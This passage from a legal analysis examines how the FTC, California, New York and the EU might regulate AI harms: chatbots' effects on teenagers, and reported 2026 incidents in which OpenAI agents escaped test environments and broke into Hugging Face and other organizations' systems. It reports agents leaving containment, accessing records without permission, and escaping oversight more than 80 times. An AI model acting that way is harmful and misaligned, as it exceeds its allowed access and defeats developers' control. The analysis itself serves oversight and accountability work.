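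COPPA also does not address most of the states' concerns. It gives no special protection to a 14-year-old, and it regulates how companies collect data rather than what chatbots say. A company could get a parent's consent, secure every record and still run a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself.

### The FTC's study of seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, create characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits.

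Answers to these questions would supply much of the evidence an unfairness case needs. A company's tests might show how often its chatbot encourages self-harm, and its records might show what a safeguard costs. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings or brought an unfairness case over a companion chatbot. On the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands about security incidents and safeguards, but those demands are part of a separate investigation.

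The delay is not unusual. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024. On that schedule, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

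## AI agents that broke into outside systems and the FTC's investigation

Unlike the teenagers in the state lawsuits, who chose to use ChatGPT, the organizations that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 had not chosen to use the AI that harmed them. The best known is Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents on experimental models in its own tests, so the harm did not come from a sale and the victims were not customers. Covering these break-ins requires a broader reading of Section 5 than any of the earlier cases did.

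### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A day earlier, the company had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

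On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

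*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the complaint, including the RubyGems code library, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the breach, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

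Anthropic has also reported agents that left test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, according to Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Many of these may prove harmless, so the total is a poor measure of how many organizations suffered damage.

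### The investigation so far

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and confirmed the investigation on September 30. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations later and to compel top executives to testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the FTC was looking for consumer protection violations. The FTC does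 not appear to have announced any further step by early December.

The FTC's choice of documents suggests that it is keeping open the option of both unfairness and deception claims under Section 5. Incident reports and records of safeguards would help it prove unfairness. It would need the marketing materials and privacy policies mainly for a deception case, to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

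The FTC may be unable to sue METR because Section 5 does not cover most nonprofits, but the agency can demand evidence from anyone who holds it. An outside evaluator's files could show what a developer knew about a model and when.

### Ferguson on agents and new laws

At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said that describing AI agents as if they were people helps companies escape liability for results they caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest statement on the subject from an administration official.

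The comparison fits an agent that does what its owner asked. If a company tells an agent to copy a rival's customer list, the company has copied the list. The comparison fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered it. OpenAI was more like a factory owner who leaves a machine running after an alarm has sounded. That owner is responsible for carelessness, and the FTC would have to prove what a careful owner would have done.

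Ferguson's position is consistent with his dissent in the Rytr case. There he objected to blaming a toolmaker for what its customers might do, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself and they caused actual intrusions.

Ferguson also said that this was not the time for new laws. Congress should consider them only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient, he said, and even then should not listen only to the leading companies. According to Walker, Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to scare Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors.

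His suspicion of the leading companies is reasonable, but lawmakers can deal with the problem by exempting small developers, as California and New York have done. Waiting is also risky, because OpenAI could lose control of its agents many more times before any court decided how closely it had to watch them.

The administration has not relied entirely on existing law. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group. In October, after what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, the group announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Unless a statute backs that mandate, a company that ignores it faces no set penalty.

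### Is a hacked company a consumer?

The unfairness test requires an injury to "consumers", but the fact that Hugging Face is a business would not by itself defeat an FTC claim. In a 2008 case about telephone equipment leases, a federal judge in Illinois accepted that small businesses and nonprofits could be consumers. But those organizations had signed the leases, whereas the attack on Hugging Face did not result from anything it had bought from OpenAI.

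The FTC has a better precedent in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website that let people create checks drawn on any bank account without proving it was theirs, and fraudsters used it to take strangers' money. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Neovi had acted unfairly even though the victims had never dealt with the company. It also held that victims whose banks repaid them had still been injured, because getting the money back took time and trouble.

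The FTC would therefore do best to focus its case on individuals, such as the employees whose records the agents reached. Several of its data security settlements have covered employees' records, although settlements don't bind courts. Hugging Face's repair bills are easier to measure than harm to those employees, but OpenAI could argue that a technology company isn't the kind of consumer Congress meant to protect.

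OpenAI could also argue that the employees lost nothing. Criminals steal birth dates to use or sell them, but a developer that recovers such data from its own agents has good reason to delete it, so identity theft is less likely than it was after the Wyndham break-ins. The employees would then have to rely on the loss of privacy itself. The FTC's commissioners accepted that as an injury in LabMD's case, but the Eleventh Circuit doubted it.

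Since 2006, Section 5 has expressly covered harm to victims abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States.

### Is a near miss a likely injury?

Many of the 80 or more losses of control may have hurt nobody. To challenge the testing program before the next intrusion, the FTC would have to show that the program was "likely to cause" substantial injury.

Suppose one in 20 losses of control harms an outside organization. Any single incident will probably be harmless, but if the developer has another 80, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 98 percent. The FTC should therefore challenge the whole program rather than a particular incident, much as it considered all of International Harvester's tractors rather than one farmer's risk of fire. This argument would work even under the Eleventh Circuit's stricter reading of "likely".

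California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of the harm that frightens people most, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event from past incidents, and if that probability is small, the stricter reading would stop the FTC from acting to prevent it.

### Avoiding the injury and weighing the tests

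OpenAI could argue that a hacked organization might have protected itself with better security. The FTC demands reasonable security, so it could hardly deny that some victims should have patched a known flaw. But California alleges that OpenAI's models can find flaws nobody knew about, and an organization cannot repair those in advance. The employees could not have protected themselves, because they did not control their employers' computers.

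The last element depends on which benefits count. OpenAI has argued that models with advanced hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. That is a real benefit, but most of it would remain if the company ran the same tests with better containment and monitoring.

Suppose outside organizations spend $30 million a year cleaning up after a developer's tests. Constant monitoring would cost the developer $12 million and prevent 60 percent of the damage, or $18 million. Because monitoring would prevent more damage than it costs, testing without it would be unfair. If monitoring also delayed a new model by two weeks, and each of 10 million users lost $1 worth of use, the total cost would rise to $22 million, more than the damage prevented, and the developer would win. The FTC would then need evidence that staff could monitor the tests without delaying the release.

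OpenAI has said that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab faces. That is a weak excuse for ignoring an alarm, but it could matter when the FTC weighs the harm against the benefits. If no developer knows how to contain its agents at a reasonable cost, the FTC cannot point to a safeguard that OpenAI skipped. It would have to challenge the tests themselves. Developers need those tests to discover dangerous behavior before release, so a rule that led them to test less could make the public less safe.

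The FTC's strongest unfairness claim would therefore be a narrow one, that OpenAI continued an evaluation after its own tool flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it lacked fair notice, since California says the company had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This claim would also be easier to defend under the major questions doctrine, because it resembles the case against Wyndham. Claiming authority over how companies may develop advanced AI would look much more like asserting a power that Congress never granted.

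### Broken safety promises

Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight but failed to follow its own policies. If the FTC finds similar statements in the marketing materials it has demanded, it can compare them with the incident records. A deception claim would not require it to decide whether Hugging Face is a consumer, assign a value to anyone's privacy or weigh the benefits of testing.

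The FTC would still have to show that OpenAI's promises mattered to customers, though it presumes that a company's express claims are material. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably does not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a business deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its files would care a great deal.

However, a deception claim fits the harm poorly because OpenAI's statements did not cause the attack on Hugging Face. The simplest remedy for deception would be an order to stop making false claims about testing, which OpenAI could obey by saying less about it. An unfairness claim would address the intrusions themselves, so the FTC would need one to justify an order about monitoring. Under either claim, a first order would probably not include a fine, and refunds would be unlikely after the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision.

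The FTC may soon have more promises to enforce, because top AI companies signed a pledge at the White House on September 29 to police their own development. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can act against companies that break these commitments. But the pledge came two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot support a deception claim about that incident. The companies also made it to the President rather than to customers, and according to Walker, its terms are similar to what they were already doing. The FTC would need a commitment specific enough to break and evidence that customers heard about it.

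Zweifel-Keegan also expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. He infers this from Ferguson's conference remark that "audit trails tell the real story". Keeping such logs is sensible, but the remark is not binding.

### California's claims

California made a similar choice. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but Stanciuc describes the state's claim under that law as being about misleading the public. For the intrusions, California relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community.

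A nuisance claim does not depend on whether the victims are consumers. It still requires some weighing, because California courts ask whether the interference is unreasonable, which depends partly on how useful the conduct is. Its main attraction is the remedy. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint companies pay to remove hazards from people's homes, decades after they had sold the paint. A court could similarly order OpenAI to pay to reduce the danger its tests create.

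The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of OpenAI's gains. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of one million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

### Why the hacking laws fit badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the obvious narrow law for a break-in. It criminalizes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, the act would plainly apply.

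The act is harder to apply to agents because liability depends on a person's intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee around the end of September that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that neither civil nor criminal hacking laws are well equipped to extend liability to what agents do. OpenAI intended to run an evaluation, and prosecutors would struggle to prove the crime unless someone there also intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

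California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened could decide a case under the act, because carelessness is not enough to violate it. An employee who knew that agents were inside another company's system and let them continue would come much closer to intending the access than one who failed to notice. Congress also barred lawsuits under the act over the negligent design of software.

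Congress could weaken the intent requirement, but that might criminalize people whose agents made honest mistakes. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that websites already have too much power to shut out agents acting for their users. They note that the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but that an early ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points toward requiring permission from the website as well as the user. Intent was a smaller obstacle in that case because Perplexity's agent visited Amazon on its users' behalf. Congress could protect ordinary users by making a developer liable only if it knew its agents were inside someone else's system and failed to stop them.

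Hugging Face might also be able to sue for trespass. Pattison and colleagues describe a 2000 case in which eBay used trespass law to stop a company whose software generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its computers. Hugging Face could probably show some damage, but its chief executive has praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

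### A nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court in late September. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The group relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission causes access to a computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The group must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

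The nonprofit may lack standing because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's highest court let an association of doctors meet that requirement with the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, and the nonprofit could try the same argument.

### Laws that set duties before an incident

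California and New York have passed narrow laws for the most advanced models, and the European Union has broader rules for general-purpose models. All three define the strongest models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
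| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, under similar thresholds | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

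California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. New York's law closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

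These duties apply before anyone gets hurt. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The known harm at Hugging Face was far below either threshold.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most reportable incidents involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that its incidents did not meet these conditions. Agents could therefore enter dozens of organizations' computers without SB 53 requiring the developer to tell California.

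The state would have a better claim under another part of SB 53, which lets it fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies, and only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. But the first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The attorney general may have preferred these broader laws because they offer stronger remedies. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

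SB 53 could still help with a deception case because it requires large developers to publicly describe their safeguards. The FTC or a state could later compare those descriptions with what happened.

The thresholds will also need revisiting because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations may also be as dangerous as one trained with just over that number. Section 5 avoids these problems because it sets no computing threshold.

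### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act allows the largest fines of the three. A developer with €30 billion in yearly sales could owe up to €900 million. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict a model's sale in Europe. If a model is powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU, the Act treats it as having systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

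By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies' best defense may be an exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it puts the escaped agents outside the act, The Next Web also reported. The Commission can point to its 2025 guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes the developer's later work on it. On that view, an experimental version of a model already on sale is still the same model, and the developer's duties continue. The Commission's argument would be much weaker for a wholly new model that had never been on sale. The act might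 then not cover agents that hacked a company during a test, even though it would cover the same agents if they did so after the model's release.
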